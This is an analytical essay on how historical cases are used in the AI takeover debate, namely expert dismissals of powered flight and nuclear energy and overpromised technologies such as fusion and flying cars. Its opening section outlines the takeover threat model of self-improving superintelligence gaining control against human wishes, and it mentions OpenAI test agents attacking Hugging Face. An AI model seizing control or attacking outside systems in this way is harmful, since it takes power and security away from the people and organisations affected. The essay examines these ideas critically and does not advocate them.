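# Dismissed Technologies and Overpromised Technologies as Precedents in the AI Takeover Debate

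## How past technologies are used to argue about AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over the world's resources and decisions against human wishes. This has never happened, so people debating whether it is plausible rely partly on the history of other inventions. Those who take the danger seriously cite dismissed technologies, which arrived after a prominent expert had called them impossible or very distant, such as the aeroplane, nuclear energy and programs that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Sceptics cite overpromised technologies, which failed to arrive by the date credible promoters had given. The usual examples are fusion power, the flying car and earlier generations of AI.

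The blog The Deep Dish, whose author has grown much less worried about AI takeover, sets out the first steps in the argument for it. Companies may be months or years from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do anything humans can. Human intelligence is probably not the upper limit, so a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, may also be possible. An AI at human level could improve its own design, use the better design to improve itself again, and so quickly far surpass humans.

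The argument for takeover also depends on a claim about goals, that a superintelligence with aims of its own could do enormous damage without hating anyone. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes a comparison that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, likes to use, that people who put up a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. In the fast version of the claim, one self-improving system takes control within days to months. The definition of takeover does not require that speed, so an objection to the fast version does not rule out slower ones.

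In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle worlds. The best score in March was 0.5%. But no AI system has lasting control over anything like the world's resources, and researchers still disagree about whether present methods lead to superintelligence.

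### The charge of magical thinking

Many critics think the argument for AI takeover relies on faith. An article published by the Social Science Research Council describes the superintelligence in these scenarios as a "quasi-magical entity". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble. Newport complains that Yudkowsky goes straight to what a superintelligence would do to people without ever explaining how anyone would build one.

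In an essay on seven mistakes people make when they predict AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argues that claims about the powers of superintelligence cannot be tested. He starts from the science writer Arthur C. Clarke's saying that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it glow, play church music and do sums, but cannot tell what its limits are. Newton knows nothing of batteries, so he might expect it to run forever, as a prism does. He might also wonder whether it turns lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in the same position with superintelligence. Nobody knows how to build one, so nobody knows its limits, and its believers can credit it with any power they like. He calls this "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument" because no observation could prove them wrong.

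This argument seems right as an answer to people who tell Brooks that he does not understand how powerful AGI will be, a reply he says he keeps getting. It is much weaker against the claim that AGI can be built, which Brooks accepts, saying he would never have gone into AI otherwise. People who don't know a technology's limits can also underestimate it as well as overestimate it. Newton would have been wrong to think the device could make gold, but equally wrong to deny that it could carry his voice across the world.

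Part of Brooks's evidence is also out of date. In 2017 he wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Newport, who is at least as skeptical of the takeover claim, mentions in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that millions of software developers use AI agents every day.

### Dismissed technologies in use

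The best-known appeal to dismissed technologies is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which argues against the idea that researchers can wait for a clear sign that AGI is near before they start work on making it safe. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and three years later oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that if the people leading the work could not see a breakthrough coming, people less involved in it have no chance.

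He infers less from the two cases than many retellings suggest. He argues that experts say "fifty years" when they mean "I don't see how to do this", and that this thought feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it was. He therefore uses the cases to show that a confident "not for decades" is weak evidence about when a technology will arrive. They do not show that AGI is close, and they have no bearing on what it would do once it arrived.

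One reader of the essay illustrated the point with a twenty-sided die rolled until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the 1 appears. Similarly, if an invention has a 1-in-50 chance of arriving in any given year, the expected wait stays at fifty years until it arrives, and the chance that it comes within the next two years is about 4%. On that model, Wilbur Wright's remark was not necessarily a mistake. This supports Yudkowsky's narrow argument but weakens the popular version, in which the experts were simply fools.

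The essayist Gwern uses flight to make a different argument: a goal that has several possible routes can still be reached if one of them fails. A critic of the Wright brothers, he writes, could have been right that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but would still have been wrong to conclude that human flight was impossible or centuries away. The same reasoning answers people who dismiss superintelligence only because they think today's language models cannot achieve it. It does not establish how long another route would take.

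Much of this writing draws on Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which grew out of essays he began in 1958, according to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. In a passage reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke* (Fabius Maximus, 2017), Clarke sorted mistaken dismissals into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the facts are already known, but the expert refuses to accept the conclusion. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" flight impossible when, as Clarke tells it, all the basic facts of aeronautics were in print. In a *failure of imagination*, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and he does not allow for that possibility. Clarke's examples are Ernest Rutherford, who mocked the idea of harnessing atomic energy before anyone had discovered uranium fission, and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835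 that we could never learn the chemistry of the stars, which the spectroscope later made possible.

Clarke's distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination matters for AI because the two accusations need different evidence. Anyone who accuses a sceptic of a failure of nerve should be able to cite the known facts that already make superintelligence feasible. Someone who alleges a failure of imagination has no such facts to cite yet, and since Clarke says breakthroughs of this kind cannot be foreseen, believers cannot date them either. Clarke's chapter also includes an example that supports the sceptics. Charles Babbage had the principles of the computer in the early nineteenth century and £17,000 of government money, but he never finished his machine because nobody could yet cut gears precisely enough. The idea was not realised until electronics arrived about a century later.

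### Overpromised technologies in use

Sceptics mostly cite AI's own record. Brooks writes that people overestimated AI in the 1960s, again in the 1980s and, he believed, once more in 2017. He labels the most ambitious forecasts, those of a runaway self-improving machine, "Techno religion!", with a prophet, a promised date (2029) and eternal life by uploading one's mind. Newport's 2026 essay calls the hope that AI will program its own successors a "warmed-over" version of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. That shows the idea is old, but Newport cites no predicted date that has passed. He does expect harm from the AI companies, but he thinks it will look like the Hugging Face attack, with more of what he calls cyber mayhem and nothing on the scale of extinction.

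Brooks supports the sceptics less clearly than this suggests. In the same essay, he quotes the futurist Roy Amara's rule that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and he thinks people most likely do underestimate AI in the long run. He disputes how soon those long-run effects will arrive.

Newport offers his own comparison, a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would first want to know why he thinks anyone can clone one. A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that talks about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the animal, and the cautious ones expected it to take fifteen years while the others said five. Other readers returned to the historical examples. One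 cited nuclear weapons and gene editing, which people once thought impossible. Another replied to the researcher by citing driverless cars and fusion reactors that are "always 15 years away".

This trading of examples is common enough that people parody it. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, drew expectations for AI from inventions such as the laser, penicillin and the aeroplane. A commenter on the post replied that the only lesson to learn from history is not to learn lessons from it. When another reader called this "a pretty wild claim", the commenter acted out both sides of the argument, with one person saying "Wright Brothers proved experts are Luddites" and the other replying "Where is the flying car I've been promised". (The flying car has been a slogan for disappointment since Peter Thiel's investment firm Founders Fund complained of getting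 "140 characters" instead, a line that The Roots of Progress quotes in *Technological stagnation*.) The commenter concluded that people can use history to support whatever they like, since they can pick the invention, the period and the measure. He advised studying the physics instead, because early measurements of atomic masses were a better guide to the power of a nuclear bomb than any trend in conventional explosives could be.

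### What a list of cases can support

Forecasters have terms for what is going wrong here. Suppose a city announces that a new tram line will open in four years. We can judge the promise by studying the route, the contractor and the budget, which is the *inside view*, or by checking how tram lines in similar cities turned out, which is the *outside view*. Those past lines are the *reference class*, the set of cases taken as similar enough to inform the forecast. If fourteen out of twenty opened late, the *base rate* of lateness is 70%, and the city should explain why its own line will do better. The commenter who preferred atomic masses to history was recommending the inside view.

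The tram also shows that "will it work?" is several questions. A prediction about it can be a claim of *feasibility* (trams can climb the hill), *timing* (the line will open within four years), *adoption* (people will ride it) or *consequence* (it will put the shops on the old high street out of business). A record of late openings is not evidence about what will happen to the shops. Wilbur Wright's fifty-year estimate was a claim about timing, and Fermi's 90% was about feasibility. The prediction of an AI takeover is a claim of consequence that depends on claims of feasibility and timing.

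Neither list gives a base rate, because the people who compiled them chose the cases for how they ended, a problem called *selection on the outcome*. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, who use several of the same examples. Aird argued that four cases are a tiny, non-random part of all the predictions experts have made about technology. In the comments, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that hand-picked cases are still some evidence if the pool is small. If history holds only a hundred or so important technologies, and flight and nuclear weapons both surprised almost the whole world, then the rate of such surprises is at least 2%. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show how far above 2% the true rate is, or what share of surprising inventions went on to escape human control.

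Korzekwa's post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change, is a more careful attempt at the outside view. He warns that his sample favours inventions that looked like sudden jumps, and he sees a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong.

A list of failed predictions can mislead when it mixes alarms about technologies with dismissals of them, as in the economist Jeffrey Miron's short 2026 essay *Will AI Destroy the World?* Miron begins with present-day warnings, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction within thirty years, and answers that we have heard this before. He lists two failed alarms, a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation and the 1960s fear of mass unemployment from automation. The same list includes failed dismissals,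 as Miron presents them, from Ken Olsen on home computers, Clifford Stoll on online commerce, Paul Krugman on the internet's economic impact and Steve Ballmer on the iPhone. He concludes from these examples that "catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". He allows that AI could turn out differently, but would bet against it.

Four of Miron's six cases do not support his conclusion. Olsen, Stoll and Ballmer underestimated adoption, and Krugman underestimated the size of an economic effect. None of them predicted a catastrophe, and a reader who generalised from their errors would expect AI to matter more than the doubters think. Of the two remaining cases, both alarms, the one about automation is fair evidence for Miron. The nuclear one is harder to judge because the weapons still exist, and eighty years without a nuclear war between great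 powers could reflect good adaptation, good luck or some of each.

### A disagreement about history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, argues that arguments from past technologies are more central to the AI debate than the participants admit. According to the paper, the dispute over whether AGI will transform society rests more on beliefs about how technology develops than on technical facts about AI. It traces the split between "transformationalists" and "skeptics" to three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. It argues that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three.

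Both camps have embarrassing forecasts in their history. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The sceptic Theodore Modis has argued for decades that growth which looks explosive is really the middle of an S-shaped curve and will flatten. In 2005, he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising.

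They nevertheless place the heavier burden on the transformationalists, who must hold that machine intelligence is feasible, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. The burden is real for someone who calls AGI inevitable but, as the two authors acknowledge, much lighter for someone who calls it plausible. Even so, requiring exponential progress looks too strong, since steady progress would reach the same place later. A sceptic who is sure that AGI will not come must also answer these three questions.

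Their study has two further limits. They deliberately set aside whether AGI would be good or bad for people, so takeover lies outside their question, since a society could be completely transformed with humans still in charge of it. Technical facts also matter more than they allow. Brooks's 2017 remark about programs and first-year students was a technical claim that sceptics could rely on, and improvements in programs' coding ability settled it.

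## Powered flight

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Orville Wright flew a petrol-driven biplane for twelve seconds. His brother Wilbur made the longest flight of the day, which lasted 59 seconds. In the previous seven years, a famous physicist, a famous astronomer, a leading newspaper and Wilbur himself had all doubted that powered flight would happen soon, or at all. Most of these doubts were narrower than a claim that flight was impossible, and one was probably half a joke, but popular retellings present them all as that claim.

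### Kelvin's letter

"Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" is usually attributed to the physicist Lord Kelvin. A University of St Andrews page quotes him as saying it in 1895, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* reports no known authentic source for the words.

In a short letter dated 8 December 1896, Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society. He was writing to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with man-lifting kites and had become the society's honorary secretary that November, according to the Archives Hub. Baden-Powell was trying to revive the society, which had shrunk to three members by the University of Houston's account. Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he had heard of. He gave no argument for this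 view and made no claim about physics.

He went further in an interview that American newspapers printed in April 1902, saying that no balloon or aeroplane would ever be practically successful. So the famous line misquotes him but reflects his general opinion. However, "practically successful" is closer to a claim about adoption than about feasibility.

### The people who expected success

Kelvin was an outsider to the subject, and many people working on it were more hopeful. In Germany, Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. In America, the engineer Octave Chanute began with weighted paper models and moved on to larger muslin-winged models carrying bricks. According to *Chanute Experiments*, Lilienthal's example gave experimenters the courage to try full-sized machines.

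The most prominent believer was Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution. He measured the lift and resistance of flat plates by whirling them on a long arm, in experiments that the magazine Flight called classic. In May 1896, seven months before Kelvin's letter, one of his unmanned steam-driven models flew successfully, as *Samuel Pierpoint Langley* recounts.

Langley then built a machine to carry a man, partly with money from the US Army. In a press statement, *The Langley Airship*, he warned that public interest might create unfounded expectations of quick results. On 7 October 1903 the machine slid off its launching track into the Potomac River with its pilot, Charles Manly, aboard. The next day the New York Times ran the front-page headline *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903).

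The "million years" comes from the paper's editorial on the subject, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The editorial supposes that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve into a good flyer, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It argues that a bird helps the process along by trying to fly, while a machine is passive matter, so mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build one that flies. It never explains the jump from ten thousand years to a million, and it is full of jokes about Manly's cork jacket, so the figure is hard to read as a serious forecast.

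The editorial also contains a better argument, which the retellings leave out. The writer granted that Langley's equations were probably right, but objected that real wood, iron and canvas never quite match the calculations, and that a flying machine probably leaves too little room for error.

The Wrights flew 69 days later, according to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019). Langley had failed again on 8 December. Two days after his failure, the Times urged him in an editorial to stop wasting his time and money on airships; Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reprints part of it. One contemporary article, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, described the hostile press as more regrettable than the failure itself.

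### Newcomb's argument from weight

Simon Newcomb, an internationally known American astronomer, was the only doubter to work out a detailed case. He made it in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, in the Independent on 22 October 1903 and in a 1906 book of essays.

In his 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb declined to answer with a plain "no" because people would remind him of philosophers who had declared things impossible that later happened. He instead asked the narrower question of whether inventors could build a flying machine without a revolutionary discovery, such as a way to control gravity.

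Newcomb's main argument was that flight gets harder as machines get larger. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its volume and therefore its weight go up eight times (2³), but its wing area goes up only four times (2²), so every square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. The engine does not make up the difference, because its power grows less than eightfold. Newcomb therefore predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. A machine that could carry a man, he argued, would need a new metal, so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton.

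Simon Newcomb predicted in 1901 that the first successful flying machine would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. His prediction was already out of date, because Samuel Langley had flown an unmanned model in 1896 that had a wingspan of about four metres and carried a steam engine.

The scaling law is correct, but it does not rule out large aircraft, because lift also grows with the square of the speed. A machine twice the size carries twice the load per square metre, which it can support by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb knew this, and explained in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) that a flat surface at any given tilt will bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He estimated that a surface ten feet square would need to move at no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man.

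This led Newcomb to a second objection, the landing. Since speed alone holds the machine up, he asked of the pilot in the 1903 article, "How is he ever going to stop?" (reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). Newcomb had made landing harder by choosing such a small wing. The Wrights' machine had about 510 square feet of wing, five times as much as his, and flew at roughly 45 feet per second. On its first flight, into a strong wind, it covered 120 feet of ground in twelve seconds, a jogging pace. Lilienthal had also been landing gliders on his feet since the early 1890s, but Newcomb mentioned neither him nor Chanute in the 1901 article or the 1906 chapter.

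According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the 1903 article, Newcomb thought the landing problem was only preliminary and the scaling law more fundamental. But he accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a builder could change the design as the machine got larger, in effect joining many small machines together, and answered that his law covered only machines built "on the same model throughout". With that restriction the law is true, but it rules out only enlarging a single design indefinitely.

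Langley built his full-sized machine on more or less the same lines as his models. He blamed the launching gear for its failure, but later engineers have suspected that the frame was too weak at the larger size. A rebuilt version got into the air in 1914, but it had been altered, so that trial proves little about the original. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* describes how an ally of Orville Wright photographed the alterations and exposed them in a letter to the New York Times.

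In his most quoted sentence, Newcomb wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", known machinery and known forms of force could make a practical machine for flying long distances. He considered this as completely demonstrated as any fact in physics. The sentence appears in the 1906 book, published more than two years after the first flights. Newcomb conceded that a material a hundred times as strong as steel, together with some unknown force, would change his conclusion.

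He also argued from history, using a version of the outside view. People had hardly ever solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors, he wrote, except by discovering a means their predecessors had never imagined. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had finally proved impossible. He recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and that people had ridiculed the scientists who rightly called the idea absurd.

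### What the Wrights found out

Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" figure comes from a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when the Aéro Club de France awarded him a gold medal. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he added that he had avoided all predictions since. He was recalling the remark seven years later, as a joke against himself, so the number may not be exact.

Wilbur Wright had reasons to be gloomy in 1901. The brothers' new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes swung the wrong way in turns.

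They dealt with the lift first. Engineers of the time calculated it with the formula

L = k × S × V² × C

where L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet, V the airspeed in miles per hour, C a number for the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of air. The accepted value of k, which dated from the eighteenth century, was 0.005. The Wrights' own tests put it near 0.0033. For their 1903 machine, with 510 square feet of wing, an airspeed of 30 miles per hour and C at about 0.5, the old constant predicts 1,150 pounds of lift and the new one 760. The machine and pilot weighed about 750. In late 1901 the brothers also built a small wind tunnel and tried some 200 wing shapes in it, which showed them that long, narrow wings did better than the stubby ones they had been using.

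Control was the harder problem. A pilot has to manage an aircraft's pitch (nose up and down), roll (tilting from side to side), and yaw (nose left and right). Lilienthal had steered by shifting his body, which was not enough in the gust that killed him. The Wrights used a movable surface in front for pitch. For roll, they ran wires to the wingtips from a cradle under the pilot's hips, so that moving sideways twisted the wings and gave one side more lift. That side also had more drag, which pulled the nose the wrong way. In 1902 they fixed this with a movable rudder at the back.

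Newcomb argued that a machine could never match a bird because a machine has no nerves or muscles, and that no mechanism could make its wings flexible enough. The Wrights relied on the pilot's nerves and muscles and used wires to bend the wings.

The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed some 80 kilograms, or 0.15 horsepower per kilogram, which was modest even then. Manly's engine for Langley produced 52 horsepower at about 94 kilograms, nearly four times as much power for its weight, but Langley's aircraft crashed into the river. The Wrights could manage with less power because their wings were efficient and because they had used their own wind tunnel data to design their propellers as rotating wings. Their engine had a crankcase made of aluminium, which a Scientific American article of 1860, also quoted by Great Aviation Quotes, had already called the proper material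 for flying machines.

### Nerve or imagination?

Clarke accused Newcomb of a failure of nerve, and the charge is fair for much of Newcomb's case. Lilienthal's landings and the petrol engine were both public knowledge, though Newcomb wrote only of steam and electricity. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize in Paris with a petrol-driven airship that travelled three and a half miles and back in half an hour, according to an account that Today in Science History reproduces. Langley's measurements had also suggested that the old constant was too high.

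Clarke exaggerates when he says that all the basic facts were in print. The Wrights did not make their wind-tunnel tests until after Newcomb's first article, and they kept most of the results to themselves. They solved the problem of turning in 1902, but their patent did not appear until 1906. Flight still needed an invention made from familiar parts. It involved no unknown law of nature, as uranium fission did, so the dismissals weren't failures of imagination in Clarke's sense either. Newcomb had explicitly ruled out that an invention was what flight needed: "We want a great discovery, not a great invention."

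Kelvin is harder to classify because he gave no reasons. Wilbur knew the field as well as anyone, and he was discouraged partly because he had trusted a published number that was wrong.

### Slow to believe it

Few people noticed the Wright brothers' 1903 flights, and many who heard of them doubted them. Chanute, who knew the brothers well, wrote in a March 1904 article, available on Today in Science History, that they seemed to have produced a successful machine. In October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in circles over a field in Ohio. Three months later the engineering editor of the London Times called attempts at artificial aviation "foredoomed to failure", according to the blog AeroSavvy.

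As late as February 1908, a New Zealand magazine's *Editorial Comment* described the French aviator Henri Farman as the leader in developing the aeroplane. He had just won £2,000 for flying 500 metres and back.

The Wrights were partly responsible for the doubts, because they did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. They feared that rivals would copy the machine before they had sold it. Most doubts ended when Wilbur began flying in front of crowds in France in August 1908, but the Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that Newcomb was still sceptical in an article that September. He died in July 1909, two weeks before Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "no possible combination" against him.

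### What the case supports

Newcomb's mistake was to mix a law of nature (weight grows faster than wing area) with assumptions about design, such as a small wing that had to fly very fast and a metal sheet that had to be stiff by itself. The Wrights got their stiffness from two light wings braced with struts and wire. An expert's claim that something is impossible deserves much less trust when it depends on today's components than when it depends on a law of nature alone. Any argument that superintelligence is impossible is worth checking for the same dependence on current components.

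But the case doesn't show how often such statements turn out wrong. People remember Newcomb's essay because the aeroplane arrived, and hardly anyone remembers the scientists who were right about the dynamite. The story can also be used by anyone. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website about Bessler's wheel, a supposed perpetual-motion machine, casts Newcomb as the confident expert and Langley as the well-funded failure. Its history is about as accurate as that in essays about AI, but it gives no reason to think that the wheel works.

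## Nuclear energy

By weight, atomic nuclei hold about a million times as much energy as any fuel that burns. Physicists worked this out within a few years of the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, but until the end of 1938 nobody knew how to release the energy on demand. The first reactor ran four years later, in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. People who take AI takeover seriously often quote the doubts that the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi expressed in 1933 and 1939. Sceptics can quote the promises people made about the same technology, above all electricity "too cheap to meter".

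Promises about nuclear energy came before doubts about it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces them to 1900, when an American chemist wondered whether radium lanterns would light bicycles. In 1903 the press claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world at thirty miles per hour. The amount of energy was about right, but radium releases it over thousands of years. An ounce gives off only a few watts of heat, while a fifty-horsepower engine needs about 37,000 watts.

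Alarm about atomic energy dates back to at least 1903, when Rutherford's colleague Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. Rutherford joked that year that a suitable detonator might turn the whole planet into helium. But he was serious when he wrote in his 1904 textbook that anyone who could control the rate of radioactive decay would get an enormous amount of energy from a little matter. He had been thinking about atomic energy for thirty years when he called it moonshine in 1933.

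### What Rutherford said

Rutherford ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, in 1932. That same year, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine there that split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, one newspaper announced that the electrical power available to mankind might multiply 160 times. Badash and colleagues think irritation with such stories provoked the remark Rutherford made to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933.

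Reports of Ernest Rutherford's words differ. In the Times of 12 September 1933, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he says that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". The version in Badash and colleagues adds the condition "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A 1939 biography, quoted in a footnote to Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), reports him as saying that we are "not likely ever" to control commercially useful atomic energy. The conditional version is compatible with a reactor nine years later, but the biography's version is a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

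Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts (the usual unit of energy for particles), and the machine had given each proton roughly half a million. To break even, about one proton in 34 would have had to split a nucleus, but far fewer than one in a million did. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among the physicists who agreed with him.

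Yudkowsky reads the moonshine remark as the view of a man who found splitting atoms laborious and judged the future by the tools he had. This reading fits the conditional version of the remark well, since the condition mentions those tools. But if Rutherford stated that condition, he made no mistake about the future, though anyone who repeats the remark without it does.

The historian John Jenkin defends Rutherford on different grounds. In a 2011 study that Backreaction summarises, he argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and played down the prospect on purpose, to postpone a terrible weapon. Rutherford had said publicly in 1916 that he hoped nobody would succeed until mankind had learned to live in peace. On the other hand, he also told an old friend in private that there was no need for alarm, because if such a thing were feasible it would have happened long ago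 on so ancient a planet. (It had happened. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit in Gabon had run as a natural reactor about two billion years ago.)

The private letter is evidence against Jenkin's theory, but Badash and colleagues place it among remarks from around 1919, well before the neutron was discovered, and Rutherford could have changed his mind later. The theory is possible but unproven. If it is true, the moonshine remark was not an honest forecast and is not evidence of how well experts predict.

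### How a chain reaction works

Cockcroft and Walton's machine used so much energy because it had to fire a stream of new protons for every nucleus it split. In a chain reaction, the nuclei that split release neutrons, which split more nuclei. Neutrons can enter a nucleus easily because its electric charge does not repel them.

Let k be the average number of neutrons from one split nucleus that go on to split another. Starting with N₀ splittings, the number after n rounds is

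N = N₀ × kⁿ

Suppose we start with a thousand splittings and wait eighty rounds. If k is 0.9, the reaction has died out. If k is exactly 1, there are still a thousand splittings per round, which is how a reactor runs steadily. If k is 1.1, there are about two million. If k is 2, even a single initial splitting leads to about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The historian Richard Rhodes, interviewed in Walker's *Richard Rhodes*, describes the Hiroshima bomb as eighty generations of doubling.

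A uranium nucleus releases about 2.5 neutrons when it splits, but k is lower because some neutrons escape and atoms absorb others without splitting. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons, since they appear throughout its volume but escape only through its surface. (Newcomb's argument against large aircraft relied on the same difference in how areas and volumes grow, which here favours size.) The *critical mass* is the smallest amount of uranium in which k reaches 1. Europhysics News (2011) notes that Rutherford's statement is true of a single reaction but not of a chain reaction.

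### What Szilard lacked

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row soon afterwards when he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could, in a large enough mass, sustain a chain reaction. He dictated this account decades later and did not give the exact day.

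When Leo Szilard wrote his 1934 patent on the nuclear chain reaction, he knew of no element that could sustain one. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014 for a study of early efforts to avert predicted dangers, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains that the patent claimed, in effect, that a chain reaction will follow if some nuclear process takes in one neutron and releases more than one. People often misread it as describing a uranium bomb or reactor. Nobody had seen such a process at the time. Szilard imagined nuclei releasing a spare neutron or two, and had not thought of a nucleus breaking in half.

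Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. This error encouraged him, unlike the wrong published number that had discouraged Wilbur Wright. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Szilard then decided to test all ninety-two elements one by one and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for the tests. Weizmann tried but failed to raise the money.

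Szilard feared that a chain reaction could set off violent explosions, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret. Wellerstein adds that Szilard did not expect a patent to stop the Germans and hoped to interest the British authorities enough to pay for research. They kept the patent secret but did not give him any money.

Rhodes and Wellerstein both say that Szilard started at the wrong end of the periodic table, but they name different elements. Neither list matches the beryllium and indium in Szilard's own account. His 1934 patent application mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that might break apart, but he did not pursue them. On 21 December 1938, after his experiments with indium failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

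That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium, so the uranium nucleus had split. Pearson (2015) calls the result "totally unexpected" in *On the belated discovery of fission*. Fermi's group in Rome had begun bombarding uranium in 1934 without recognising that nuclei were splitting. Szilard heard about the Berlin result in January and telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

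Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and says there was no good reason in 1934 to think his idea would work. He seems right about the evidence, though £2,000 would have been a small price to test the idea. Clarke attributes the doubters' mistake to a failure of imagination, which fits. Szilard, unlike them, had allowed for an undiscovered fact, but he too gave up after looking for five years.

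### Fermi's ten per cent

Early in 1939 Szilard asked I. I. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to pass a message to Fermi, who had just arrived there. Szilard thought that uranium very probably released neutrons when it split and that this might lead to bombs, so he wanted physicists to keep quiet about it, but Fermi replied "Nuts!"

Fermi told Rabi and Szilard there was a "remote possibility" that fission would release neutrons and so make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

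Yudkowsky's essay turns Fermi's 10% estimate into 90% confidence that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. That figure is correct if Szilard accurately remembered the estimate some twenty years later. But the wording suggests that Fermi rejected the idea, when he had already thought of it independently and raised it at a meeting in Washington. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years away. He admits that he did not keep the citation, so it is best not to rely on this second story.

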